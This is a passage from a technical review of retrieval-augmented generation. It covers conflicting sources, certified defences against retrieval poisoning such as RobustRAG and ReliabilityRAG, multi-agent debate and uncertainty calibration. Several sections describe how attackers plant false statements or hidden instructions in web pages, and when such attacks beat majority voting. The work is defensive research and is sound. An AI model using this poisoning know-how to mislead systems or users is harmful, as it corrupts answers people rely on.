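Most of these methods try to resolve a conflict by choosing one answer. This is appropriate for the capital of France, but not for Michael Jordan's birth year, where the passages disagree because they describe different people. Astute RAG, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, has the model write down what it knows, group those statements and the retrieved passages by whether they agree, and answer from the most reliable group. The table compares Astute RAG with putting all the passages in the prompt. FaithEval questions have one right answer, AmbigDocs questions have several, and RAMDocs adds false and irrelevant passages to questions from AmbigDocs.

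| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 37.1% | 54.2% → 46.8% | 32.6% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% → 44.6% | 41.2% → 39.8% | 20.6% → 20.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 34.0% | 51.5% → 15.0% | 25.0% → 13.0% |

Choosing one group helped all three models when there was one right answer but hurt them all when there were several. Wang and colleagues' system, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the results, did better on all three datasets.

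Reporting every disagreement has the opposite weakness. A response that offers Paris and Lyon as two views treats a false passage as one side of a real dispute, and RAMDocs rightly counts such responses as wrong. A system therefore has to work out why the sources disagree. Mishra and colleagues vary the response by cause, with a balanced summary for conflicting opinions and a firm correction for an outdated claim. But giving their trained models the correct conflict type improved compliance with these rules by only about one percentage point, so identifying the type does not seem to be the main difficulty.

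CARE-RAG sends its conflict report to the model that writes the answer, so the user sees the disagreement only if that model mentions it. Its instructions encourage the model to express uncertainty when it can't reconcile the evidence, although exact-match scoring gives no credit for this. Showing the report to the user would make most sense when the documents can't settle the question, provided it names the sources and their dates so that the user can check which is more recent or more authoritative.

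The system can only report a disagreement if it finds one. If every retrieved passage repeats the same false claim, comparing the passages will not reveal the error. CARE-RAG could still catch it if the model's stored knowledge is correct, but a model trained to rely only on the documents would probably repeat the claim and cite them as support.

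## Answering from each source separately and combining the results

When a model reads all its passages in one prompt, a single false passage can change how it uses the others. A more cautious approach is to have the model answer from each source separately and then combine the answers, so a bad source directly affects only the answer drawn from it. If only a few sources are bad, a developer can prove how many the system will tolerate.

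### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach to defend against attackers who plant false statements or hidden instructions in web pages. Its system, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups of neighbouring search results. By default it retrieves ten passages and puts each in its own group. The model answers from each group separately, or replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant.

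For multiple-choice questions, a program then counts the votes. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG combines text in two ways.

In the first method, a program extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. If n groups gave an answer, it keeps the keywords whose count is at least the smaller of 0.2n and 3. The model then answers the question from these keywords without seeing any passage. When all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs a count of 2, so one malicious passage cannot get "Fuji" onto the list however often it repeats the word. If two malicious passages both lead to the answer "Fuji", the program keeps the word, and the model then has to choose between "Fuji" and "Everest".

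In the second way, the model computes next-token probabilities once per group at each step, and the program adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one bad group can change a token's total by at most 1. If the gap between the two highest totals is above a set threshold, the program picks the top token. Otherwise, it picks the token the model would write without any documents.

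### Deriving a certificate

A robustness certificate is a proof that the answer to a particular question stays correct whatever an attacker writes in up to k′ passages. The proof doesn't apply if more than k′ passages are bad. Conformal prediction instead guarantees an average error rate over many questions.

Suppose ten isolated passages vote 7 for A, 2 for B and 1 for neither. The most damaging change an attacker can make to one passage is to turn a vote for A into a vote for B. With v_A and v_B for the original counts, k′ corrupted passages leave A with at least v_A − k′ votes and B with at most v_B + k′. A is certain to win if

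v_A − k′ > v_B + k′, or k′ < (v_A − v_B) / 2

The margin here is 5, so A still wins if two passages are corrupted, since the vote is then at worst 5 to 4. If three are corrupted, A can lose 4 to 5.

The argument also works in reverse. If the observed vote is 7 to 2 for A and at most two passages are corrupt, A would also have won with the original passages. But those passages could themselves be wrong, so the vote alone doesn't prove that A is true.

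Xiang and colleagues mostly test a weaker attacker who can add passages but not edit existing ones. The added passages push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. If the three lowest-ranked passages are the ones that didn't vote for A, an attacker who adds three passages replaces only those, and A still wins 7 to 3.

Certifying the keyword method takes more work. Some keywords have counts high enough to survive any attack, some can never reach the threshold, and the attacker controls the rest. The certification program has the model answer the question using every possible combination of the keywords the attacker controls, and certifies the question only if all the answers are right. Certification requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it can test a system beforehand but can't check live answers.

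### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, and 100 from Natural Questions, with passages from Google Search. The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 7B when the attacker can add one passage to the ten. "Attacked" means accuracy against one particular attack, in which the added passage repeats false text supporting a wrong answer.

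| Method | RealtimeQA: clean | Certified | Attacked | Natural Questions: clean | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages in one prompt | 61% | none | 9% | 57% | none | 33% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% | 56% | 31% | 55% |
| RobustRAG, next-token probabilities | 61% | 31% | 60% | 53% | 36% | 51% |

RobustRAG lost little or no accuracy under the attack, but the certificates cover only about half to two thirds of the questions it answered correctly. The certificates hold even if an attacker can make the model write anything from the bad passage, which real attacks may not achieve. Accuracy against the worst possible attack therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under this attack.

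Certificates are easier to get for multiple-choice questions, where Mistral 7B had 81% clean accuracy and 71% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy fell to 59% when the attacker could edit an existing passage. On biographies, answering from each source separately lost useful detail. The keyword method scored 64.8 out of 100 with Mistral, compared with 78.4 for ordinary retrieval.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Running the model ten times does not take ten times as long, because each run reads only one passage.

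### Later methods

RobustRAG (2024) used models from 2023, and later systems have beaten it in several tests. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the language model answer from each document separately. An NLI model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. Finally, the language model reads the chosen documents together instead of working from a list of keywords.

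In tests with ten documents, at most one of which contained a planted instruction, this method beat RobustRAG's keyword version in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and attack setting. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the method's accuracy without an attack was 66.0%, compared with 60.4% for RobustRAG and 66.6% for ordinary retrieval. When the attacker controlled the top-ranked document, its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 57.6% for RobustRAG and 31.2% for ordinary retrieval.

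The guarantee is weaker, though. It applies when the number of documents is large, at most a fifth of them are bad, and the NLI model makes few mistakes. For ten documents with two bad ones, the theorem's condition would require the NLI model to wrongly find a contradiction between good answers less than 6.25% of the time. The model's overall error rate is about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those rates include other kinds of mistakes, but they leave little reason to think the condition holds in practice.

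*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) avoids running the language model separately on each source. It forms every set of three from eight passages, turns each set into an embedding, and picks the set at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of the sets. The language model receives a weighted average of that set's embeddings. This took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG.

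With Mistral 7B under attack on HotpotQA, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer less often than RobustRAG (3% against 24%), but it was also right less often (37% against 56%). With Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, PRA-RAG was better on both measures. PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far an attack can move the embedding, which doesn't ensure a correct answer. The certificate also requires more than half of the 56 sets to be clean, which is true with one bad passage (35 clean sets) but not with two (20).

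### Debate between model instances

Voting discards valid answers that few passages support, such as the birth year of the professor Michael Jordan when most passages describe the basketball player. Wang and colleagues, who built the RAMDocs questions, use a debate instead. Their system, MADAM-RAG, has a separate instance of the same model answer from each document. Another instance, the aggregator, summarises the answers and tries to work out whether they conflict because of an error or because they concern different people. The answering instances receive this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

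With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on FaithEval's single-answer questions was 27.3% when all the documents were in one prompt. Answering from each document separately and combining the answers with an aggregator raised it to 37.8%, and three rounds of debate raised it to 43.1%, so most of the gain came before any debate. On RAMDocs, the full system reached only 34.4%, up from 32.6%.

Debate also gives up RobustRAG's isolation, because an instance with a false document can persuade the others. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested this with GPT-5-mini on 921 questions, adding to the collection one false document per question that described the correct answer as outdated. Among the questions each system had answered correctly without the attack, the attack succeeded on 81.9% with ordinary retrieval and 45.5% with a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG. The rate was about the same, 43.8%, for a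 single model that could run further searches.

The reimplementation also did poorly on clean documents. It answered 56.6% of questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary retrieval, and gave no definite answer to 41.4%. Korn warns that this may be partly because the reimplementation differed from the original by showing instances each other's full responses instead of a summary. The result is therefore stronger evidence that debate can fail than that it usually fails.

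Other systems divide the evidence differently. In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025), one side answers from the retrieved documents and a challenger answers from stored knowledge. The biomedical system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) starts each instance with three random documents, which it can keep or replace between rounds. Any such design needs a comparison with a single model that uses the same amount of computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that a single model does better when both have the same budget of reasoning tokens.

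### When bad passages are not a small minority

All these methods need useful passages to outnumber bad ones. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are corrupt. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that removes passages that attract unusually high attention from the model. The paper also points out that no method can guarantee robustness against a majority of bad passages without outside evidence.

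Only passages that answer the question count toward the majority. If three of ten passages support A and seven produce "I don't know", an attacker who edits two of the three to support B wins the vote 2 to 1, even though 80% of the passages are untouched. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones contain the answer.

### When several pages copy one source

A certificate assumes a limit on the number of bad passages, but one mistake can spread to many pages. Suppose a news agency gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening and eight websites copy it, while two independent pages have the right year. The false year wins 8 to 2. By the formula above, two corrupted passages could not change that result, even though it comes from a single error. Counting each original source once would give 2 to 1 for the right year.

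Independence is what makes a large vote informative. If nine sources are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (assuming that each question has two possible answers). If all nine copy one source, it is right 70% of the time. For cases in between, a standard formula gives the number of independent sources that would make the vote share equally precise:

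n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two sources' errors. Nine sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

The answers can also share errors even when the documents don't, because the same model reads them all. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts a source's error more often when the error matches a wrong answer that was already plausible under the model. It also cautions that three instances sharing a model family or document collection may provide much less independent information than three independent instances would. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) states that instances that share corrupted text can amplify it.

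Removing duplicate pages only partly helps, because a rewritten copy can look like a new source. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicates and then discards suspicious clusters of similar passages. Its stated limitation is that it can mistake honest documents that closely agree for a coordinated attack. The text alone may not show whether two pages agree because both are right or because one copied the other, so a system needs to know where each page got its information.

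Sources can also disagree legitimately. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) answered transplant patients' questions from several institutions' handbooks and found that the handbooks often disagreed. A vote would give the most common advice, which might differ from that of the patient's own hospital.

### When the answer needs two documents

Suppose a user asks where the architect of a certain bridge was born. One passage names the architect, and another gives the architect's birthplace without mentioning the bridge. Neither passage is enough on its own, so a model that answers from each one separately may answer "I don't know" every time.

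Larger groups help only if the passages needed for an answer end up together. With ten passages in random order and groups of two, the chance that two needed passages share a group is 1 in 9. Even then, only one of the five groups can answer, and an attacker who corrupts that group controls the result. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. That should work if the system can find the architect's name first, but a wrong name would make the second search useless.

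Tan, Zheng and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions generally need two passages. Without an attack, its accuracy was 57% with Mistral and 44% with Vicuna, compared with 55% for ordinary retrieval with either model, so isolation does not always fail on such questions. This is possibly because of the keyword threshold. When five or fewer passages produce an answer, a keyword needs to appear only once, so the final prompt can include facts from different passages. But a malicious keyword that appears once also gets through, which may be why attacks on Mistral succeeded 24% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 9% on Natural Questions.

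ReliabilityRAG doesn't fully solve the problem, although its last step reads several documents together. In the experiments, it first dropped every document that produced "I don't know", which could remove both passages about the architect.

### The vote margin as an uncertainty score

The vote margin also measures confidence. A vote of 7 to 2 gives A 70% of the passages, and A still wins if up to two are corrupted, but a single corrupted passage can change the result of a 5 to 4 vote. Unlike agreement among repeated samples, the margin shows whether the answer holds when the evidence changes, so it might expose some errors that repeated sampling misses.

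Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct. Votes of 3 to 0 and 9 to 0 are both unanimous, but the winning answer would survive one corrupted passage in the first vote and four in the second. The eight copied pages would also produce high confidence in a false answer.

The main experiments on RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG measure accuracy and resistance to attack, but not whether answers with larger margins are right more often. Tan, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a smaller bound on the embedding's movement indicates a lower risk of a successful attack, but their results don't support using the bound to compare models. On HotpotQA with the main poisoning attack, the bound was larger for Vicuna (1.87) than for Qwen3-8B (0.95), yet the attack succeeded 0% of the time against Vicuna and 9% against Qwen3-8B.

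A developer could easily test calibration by sorting past questions by their margin and the number of passages that answered, then measuring accuracy in each group. The test should include copied sources and planted passages as well as ordinary search results, because an 8 to 2 vote may be reliable when the sources are independent but worthless when one person wrote the eight that agree.

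## What retrieved documents do to confidence

Researchers designed most uncertainty scores for questions asked without documents. Adding a retrieved passage to the prompt can change both the answer and its uncertainty score, which often falls even when the passage doesn't help.

### Five conditions for a good score

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five conditions that an uncertainty score should meet. Each compares the uncertainty of a model's answer without a document to that of its answer with one.

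| Condition | Answer after adding the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Supports the answer | Fall |
| 2 | Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| 3 | Changed | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Fall |
| 4 | Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise |
| 5 | Unchanged | Neither (it is irrelevant) | Stay about the same |

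For example, a model might name Wembley as Manchester United's stadium and switch to Old Trafford after reading a passage about the club. Condition 3 then requires less uncertainty about Old Trafford than there was about Wembley.

The conditions assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. Conditions 3 and 4 then follow from the principle that right answers should have lower uncertainty than wrong ones. The other three rest on intuition. No condition covers the case where the answer changes and the document contradicts both the old answer and the new one.

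Soudani and colleagues tested seven scores on Llama 2 Chat 7B and Mistral 7B, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. The scores were predictive entropy, semantic entropy, a version of each that gives more weight to important tokens, and three graph measures. In the main test, an answer counted as supported if it matched the recorded answer.

On average, nearly all the scores met conditions 1 and 3, and none met condition 2. Some of the entropy scores met condition 4, but only on TriviaQA. Results for condition 5 were mixed. With Mistral, all seven scores met it on PopQA, two met it on Natural Questions and none met it on TriviaQA.

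In these results, uncertainty fell in almost every situation, even when it should not have. For Llama on PopQA with ordinary search results, average semantic entropy fell from 3.79 to 3.16 under condition 1, where it should fall, and from 4.10 to 3.38 under condition 2, where it should rise. Even a random document can lower uncertainty. For Mistral on PopQA, the graph measure that estimates the number of meanings fell from 4.18 without a document to 1.08 with an irrelevant one, the same value as with a document containing the answer.

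Part of the fall may come from the prompt, which limited answers to ten tokens only when it included a document. Shorter answers leave less room for the samples to differ. The models may also have given the same refusal for many irrelevant documents, which would count as certainty under an agreement measure. Llama's results fit this explanation. On PopQA, its semantic entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 when it kept its answer despite an irrelevant document, so the overall fall from 4.86 to 4.37 must come from questions on which its answer changed.

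### Correcting a score for support

Soudani and colleagues use the conditions to design a correction that multiplies an existing uncertainty score U:

U_corrected = (k₄ − α) × U

α = k₁ × same + k₂ × support(old answer) + k₃ × support(new answer)

Here "same" is the probability that the two answers mean the same thing, and each support value, from 0 to 1, comes from a model that compares an answer with the document. For the best version, a search over 300 questions per dataset gave values of 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20 for k₁ to k₄. If the answer is unchanged and fully supported, α is 1 and the correction multiplies U by 0.2. If it is unchanged but has no support, α is 0.05 and the correction multiplies U by 1.15.

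The best version measures support with MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against a text. With Llama, it raised AUROC by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the score and the dataset. With Mistral, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6.

These gains are weaker evidence for the conditions than Soudani and colleagues suggest. With Llama on Natural Questions, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76, while the share of questions that met condition 2 fell from 34% to 33%. The correction is too small to make the scores meet condition 2. On PopQA, average semantic entropy would have to be multiplied by 1.21 just to return from 3.38 to 4.10, and the factor for an unchanged answer without support is only 1.15. A simpler explanation for the gains is that a good support checker adds useful information, since support for the new answer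 has 90% of the weight in α. Testing the support value on its own would show how much the original uncertainty score still contributes.

### Stated confidence and noisy passages

The same problem affects stated confidence. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, with three Wikipedia passages per question. Average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and search program. It was much lower on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, than on the other three datasets.

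These figures don't show that the passages caused the poor calibration, because the models were answering hard questions with whatever the search returned. A controlled test by Liu, Wang and colleagues is more informative. It started with one passage that contained the answer, then added two noisy passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives averages over the four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, with ranges covering different positions of the correct passage.

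| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.16 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Correct passage and two related but insufficient ones | 0.14 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Correct passage and two false ones | 0.45–0.53 | 0.43–0.60 |

False passages did by far the most damage. Adding them left average confidence about the same but made the answers less accurate. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so this alone is enough to raise it. If average confidence stays at 90% while accuracy falls from 85% to 45%, ECE must be at least 0.45.

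Irrelevant and insufficient passages, by contrast, made the models more confident, although they added nothing that could help answer the question. The added length itself seems to raise confidence.

### Three rules and 2,000 training examples

NOVA, short for noise-aware verbal confidence calibration, trains a model to follow three rules:

1. If the passages contradict one another, give the answer and confidence that the model would give without documents.
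2. If some passages are irrelevant, answer as if they were absent.
3. If no passage helps, rely on stored knowledge.

The training questions come from HotpotQA. Each comes with three passages in one of three mixtures: the correct passage with at least one false one, the correct passage with irrelevant or insufficient ones, or no useful passage. The model being trained writes 16 responses to each question. In each response, it judges every passage, judges whether the passages together point to one answer, applies the rules, and gives an answer and a confidence.

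A program then discards responses with missing parts, wrong judgments of the passages or no mention of the rules. For each remaining question, it keeps the response with the lowest Brier score. Balancing the three mixtures leaves 1,945 of the original 96,000 responses for ordinary supervised training.

The table compares NOVA with a plain prompt and with a prompt that states the rules but involves no training. All figures are averages over the four datasets, with artificial noise.

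| Model | ECE: plain | ECE: rules in prompt | ECE: NOVA | AUROC: plain | AUROC: rules in prompt | AUROC: NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

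NOVA lowered ECE by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Stating the rules in the prompt achieved about half that reduction without training, but it made the ranking of answers worse in three of the four models. The clearest benefit of training is therefore better ranking. Training on the same answers and confidences without the written judgments helped much less, and it raised ECE in both DeepSeek models.

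*NOVA* also reports a gain of 8.0 points "out of distribution", but the test was narrower than that term suggests. It used two of the same four datasets, with five passages per question instead of three. The results with real search are better evidence that the training transfers. There, the training cut ECE by 14.6 points with a word-matching search program and by 19.1 points with one based on embeddings.

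Confidence remains poorly calibrated after training. All four trained models still have an ECE above 0.25 in the main test, which Liu, Wang and colleagues cite as unsatisfactory. Llama's accuracy also fell by about 5 points, while the other models gained 1 to 2.

This may be partly because of how the program selects training responses. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 2 of 16 attempts. A right answer with 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.01, and a wrong answer with 20% confidence scores 0.04, so the program keeps the right answer. The model then trains on "90%" for a question it usually gets wrong. CalibSFT avoids this problem by mixing each question's success rate into the target.

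The filters also don't compare a response with what the model would say without documents, although the first and third rules require that. They check that the reasoning refers to the rules, so a model can learn to cite a rule and lower its confidence without returning to its original answer or confidence.

### One question, opposite advice

Liu, Wang and colleagues give an example in which three passages name three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*. With a plain prompt, Llama picked a wrong planet with 80% confidence. After training, its confidence was 10%. The lower confidence seems sensible here, but under the first rule, the model should disregard passages that may still contain useful evidence. The five conditions have the opposite weakness because they assume the document is true.

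Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Without documents, a model answers 1932 with a confidence of 0.6. A search then returns two passages that give 1934 and one that gives 1932, and the model switches to 1934.

The five conditions don't strictly apply because the passages disagree, but a system built on the correction function would still compute a score. If the checker finds full support for both years, α is 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95, and the function cuts the uncertainty of the answer 1934 to a quarter of its original value. Under NOVA's first rule, the model would ignore all three passages and answer 1932 with a confidence of 0.6.

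Which advice is better depends on the sources. Assume that the bridge opened in one of those two years and that each passage is independently right 80% of the time. One passage for each year cancels out, which leaves one extra passage for 1934. The odds of 1934 against 1932 are then

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 2.67,

or a probability of 0.73. The model should switch to 1934, but with only moderate confidence. If each passage is right 99% of the time, the probability rises to 0.985, and the correction function's advice is about right. And if one of the 1934 passages copied the other, the two count as a single source, the evidence cancels out, and the best answer is 1932 at 0.6, exactly as NOVA's rule says.

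To choose between these answers, a system needs some estimate of how reliable and independent its sources are. The correction function and NOVA both use a fixed assumption instead. The correction function is reasonable for a company's checked manuals, and NOVA's rule is safer for open web search when the model is already accurate on the subject.

### Testing retrieval with multiple-choice questions

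Both studies used short factual questions. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, including code, mathematics, health claims and news summaries. It turned every task into multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem that different wordings cause in free-text answers. It measured uncertainty by the size of a conformal prediction set with a 90% coverage target, averaged over the LAC and APS versions.

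The table compares Llama 3.1 8B without documents and with ordinary retrieval of ten documents.

| Task | Accuracy: without → with documents | Options in the set: without → with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a description to a code change | 21% → 76% | 4.64 → 2.46 |
| Checking scientific claims | 45% → 70% | 2.59 → 1.94 |
| Checking claims in conversations | 47% → 72% | 2.55 → 2.05 |
| General questions (CRAG) | 55% → 68% | 2.61 → 2.29 |
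| Checking health claims | 45% → 54% | 2.62 → 2.65 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 34% → 40% | 3.48 → 3.54 |
| Choosing a news summary | 36% → 37% | 2.94 → 2.77 |
| Completing short programs (ODEX) | 88% → 86% | 1.66 → 1.69 |

Retrieval helped most on code changes, where the model had been close to guessing. A version that searches with several rewordings of the question did even better, reaching 82% accuracy with sets averaging 2.19 options. The test had only 82 questions, but the gain is far too large to be due to chance. On ODEX, retrieval slightly increased uncertainty and lowered accuracy by about four questions out of 219, a loss so small that it is better described as no benefit than as harm.

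Accuracy can improve while uncertainty stays high. On health claims, accuracy rose by 9 points, but the prediction sets still contained nearly all of the three options. REPLUG, a system that reads each document separately and averages the resulting probabilities, reached 73% accuracy on code changes with sets of 4.63 options on average. Its sets contained the right answer 97% of the time, well above the target, so they were larger than necessary. Averaging tends to flatten the probabilities, so even a good ranking of options looks uncertain.

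Retrieval clearly reduced accuracy when the documents came from the wrong subject. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the documents for conversation claims with medical ones. The prompt also showed the model its own earlier confidence. For the seven systems built on Llama, accuracy was 43% without documents and 31% to 38% with them. In the system that rewords the question, accuracy fell to 34% but the average set grew only from 2.55 options to 2.59, so a user watching the set size would have had almost no warning of the drop.

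Retrieving more documents can also make results worse. On code changes, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 500 cut the rewording system's accuracy from 82% to 68% and enlarged its sets. On CRAG, the same increase raised accuracy by 2 points.

The multiple-choice format removes much of what makes retrieval risky. The right answer is always on the list, so the model only has to recognise it. A false passage that names Lyon can't lead the model to answer "Lyon" unless Lyon is one of the options. The model also chooses a summary or code instead of writing it, so it can't add an unsupported detail or get the answer partly right. The results also give little evidence about scores such as semantic entropy, which depend on deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing, because multiple-choice answers don't require that decision.

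The format may also add uncertainty. For some datasets, Gemini wrote the incorrect options, and an NLI model checked that the correct answer appeared to imply at least one of them. This makes the questions harder, but any option that the correct answer really implies is also true, as "a city in France" is when the answer is "Paris". People checked the finished questions, which should have removed the most obvious cases.

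### Changing the search as well as the answer

Newer systems search several times and reason between searches, so a mistake in the first search can misdirect the later ones. Sampling several answers from the same final set of documents won't reveal the mistake, because it affects every sample.

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, address this with R2C, which stands for retrieval-augmented reasoning consistency. It works in four steps:

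1. Run the system normally and record each thought, search query and document, along with the final answer.
2. Pick one of three changes at random. The first rewords a search query. The second has the model treat the documents found so far as unhelpful or misleading and write a new query. The third has it summarise the documents and check its final answer against them.
3. Apply the change, at a random step for the first two and at the end for the third, and let the system continue to a new answer. If the third change finds no fault, the answer stands.
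4. Repeat the second and third steps, ten times in the main experiments. The confidence is the share of new answers that match the original.

An answer that depends on the exact wording of one query will tend to score lower than one the system reaches in several ways.

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi tested R2C on five systems and three datasets, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model. R2C's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for P(True), 0.74 for agreement among complete fresh runs and 0.58 for semantic entropy. R2C retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for the fresh runs. With three altered runs, it reached about the same AUROC as competing agreement methods did with ten, and generated roughly 700 tokens instead of 1,700. R2C also had the highest average AUROC with Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini.

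Using R2C to decide when to abstain was right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the best competing method. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because the five systems answered only 28% of the questions correctly on average, so abstaining every time would have been right 72% of the time. The grading required an exact match with a recorded answer, which probably counted some correct answers as wrong.

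R2C tests whether an answer stays the same when the route changes, but different routes can lead to the same false claim if many websites repeat it. The final check would probably miss such a claim too, because it tests whether the documents support the answer and whether the answer is correct "given the available evidence".

### Supported answers and true answers

Support from a source and truth can come apart in both directions, as with the capital of France:

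| Passage names | Model answers | Supported | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Lyon | Lyon | Yes | No |
| Lyon | Paris | No | Yes |
| Paris | Lyon | No | No |

The correction function gives the second answer low uncertainty and the third high uncertainty, which is right for support and wrong for truth.

Stated confidence also seems to depend on whether the passages support the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B noisy passages without the correct one. With irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.27 and its AUROC 0.74, so its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. With false passages, ECE rose to 0.78 and AUROC fell to 0.42, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones, presumably because the model was surer when it repeated a passage than when it contradicted one.

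Researchers can measure how much an answer depends on its retrieved document. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) does this for questions about images by recomputing the finished answer's token probabilities without the image, without the retrieved text, and without either. A small trained model uses these and the original probabilities to predict whether the answer is right, which raised AUROC by 3.8% on average. If "Lyon" is probable with the passage and improbable without it, the answer comes from the passage. A correct answer that the model didn't know before would show the same pattern, so whether it is a warning sign depends on the passage.

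A confidence in truth therefore needs a second number besides support. If S means that the source supports the answer and T that the answer is true,

P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) + P(not S) × P(T | not S)

Suppose a checker gives a 95% chance that a passage supports the answer, and that 80% of supported answers from that collection are true, compared with 30% of unsupported ones. The probability that the answer is true is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775, far below the checker's 95%. With a well-maintained technical manual, nearly all supported answers may be true, and the support score is then a fair substitute for confidence. For a web search, a developer can estimate the share of supported answers that are true by checking a sample of them against independent sources, separately for each kind of site.

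## Using uncertainty to decide when to search, answer or abstain

An estimate that an answer is 78% likely to be true is of little use until a system acts on it. A system that combines retrieval with an uncertainty score can run as a loop:

1. The model drafts an answer, with or without documents.
2. A program estimates how likely the draft is to be right.
3. The system gives the answer, searches again, changes how much weight each source gets, reports a disagreement among the sources, or abstains.
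4. After a new search or a change of weights, the model writes a new draft and the loop repeats.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey this use of uncertainty to control what a model does next.

### A decision rule with costs

Let p be the probability that the draft is right, and let a right answer cost nothing. Write C_E for the cost of an error, C_S for a search and C_A for abstaining. The expected costs are:

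Answer now: (1 − p) × C_E

Abstain now: C_A

Search once, then choose: C_S + the average of min[(1 − p′) × C_E, C_A]

Here p′ is the confidence in the best answer after the search, and the average runs over what the search might return. Answering beats abstaining when

p > 1 − C_A / C_E

Suppose a customer asks a support assistant whether a warranty covers a repair. A wrong answer costs the company £10, handing the question to staff costs £2, and a search costs £0.50 including the delay. The assistant should answer only if p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.8, but its draft has a p of 0.6. On similar questions, a search has found the relevant clause 70% of the time. Finding the clause raises p to 0.95, and failing to find it lowers p to 0.4.

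| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.4 × £10 = £4.00 |
| Hand over now | £2.00 |
| Search, then choose | £0.50 + 0.7 × £0.50 + 0.3 × £2 = £1.45 |

The assistant should search. If that search fails and a second has only a 20% chance of finding the clause, searching again would have an expected cost of £0.50 + 0.2 × £0.50 + 0.8 × £2 = £2.20. Handing over costs £2, so the assistant should do that instead. If a draft has a 0.97 probability of being correct, answering has an expected cost of £0.30, which is less than the £0.50 cost of a search, so the assistant should answer without searching.

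The search might also return two conflicting policy documents. If we value the customer's effort in reading both at £1 and there is a 5% chance that neither is right, reporting the conflict has an expected cost of £1.50, which is still cheaper than handing over.

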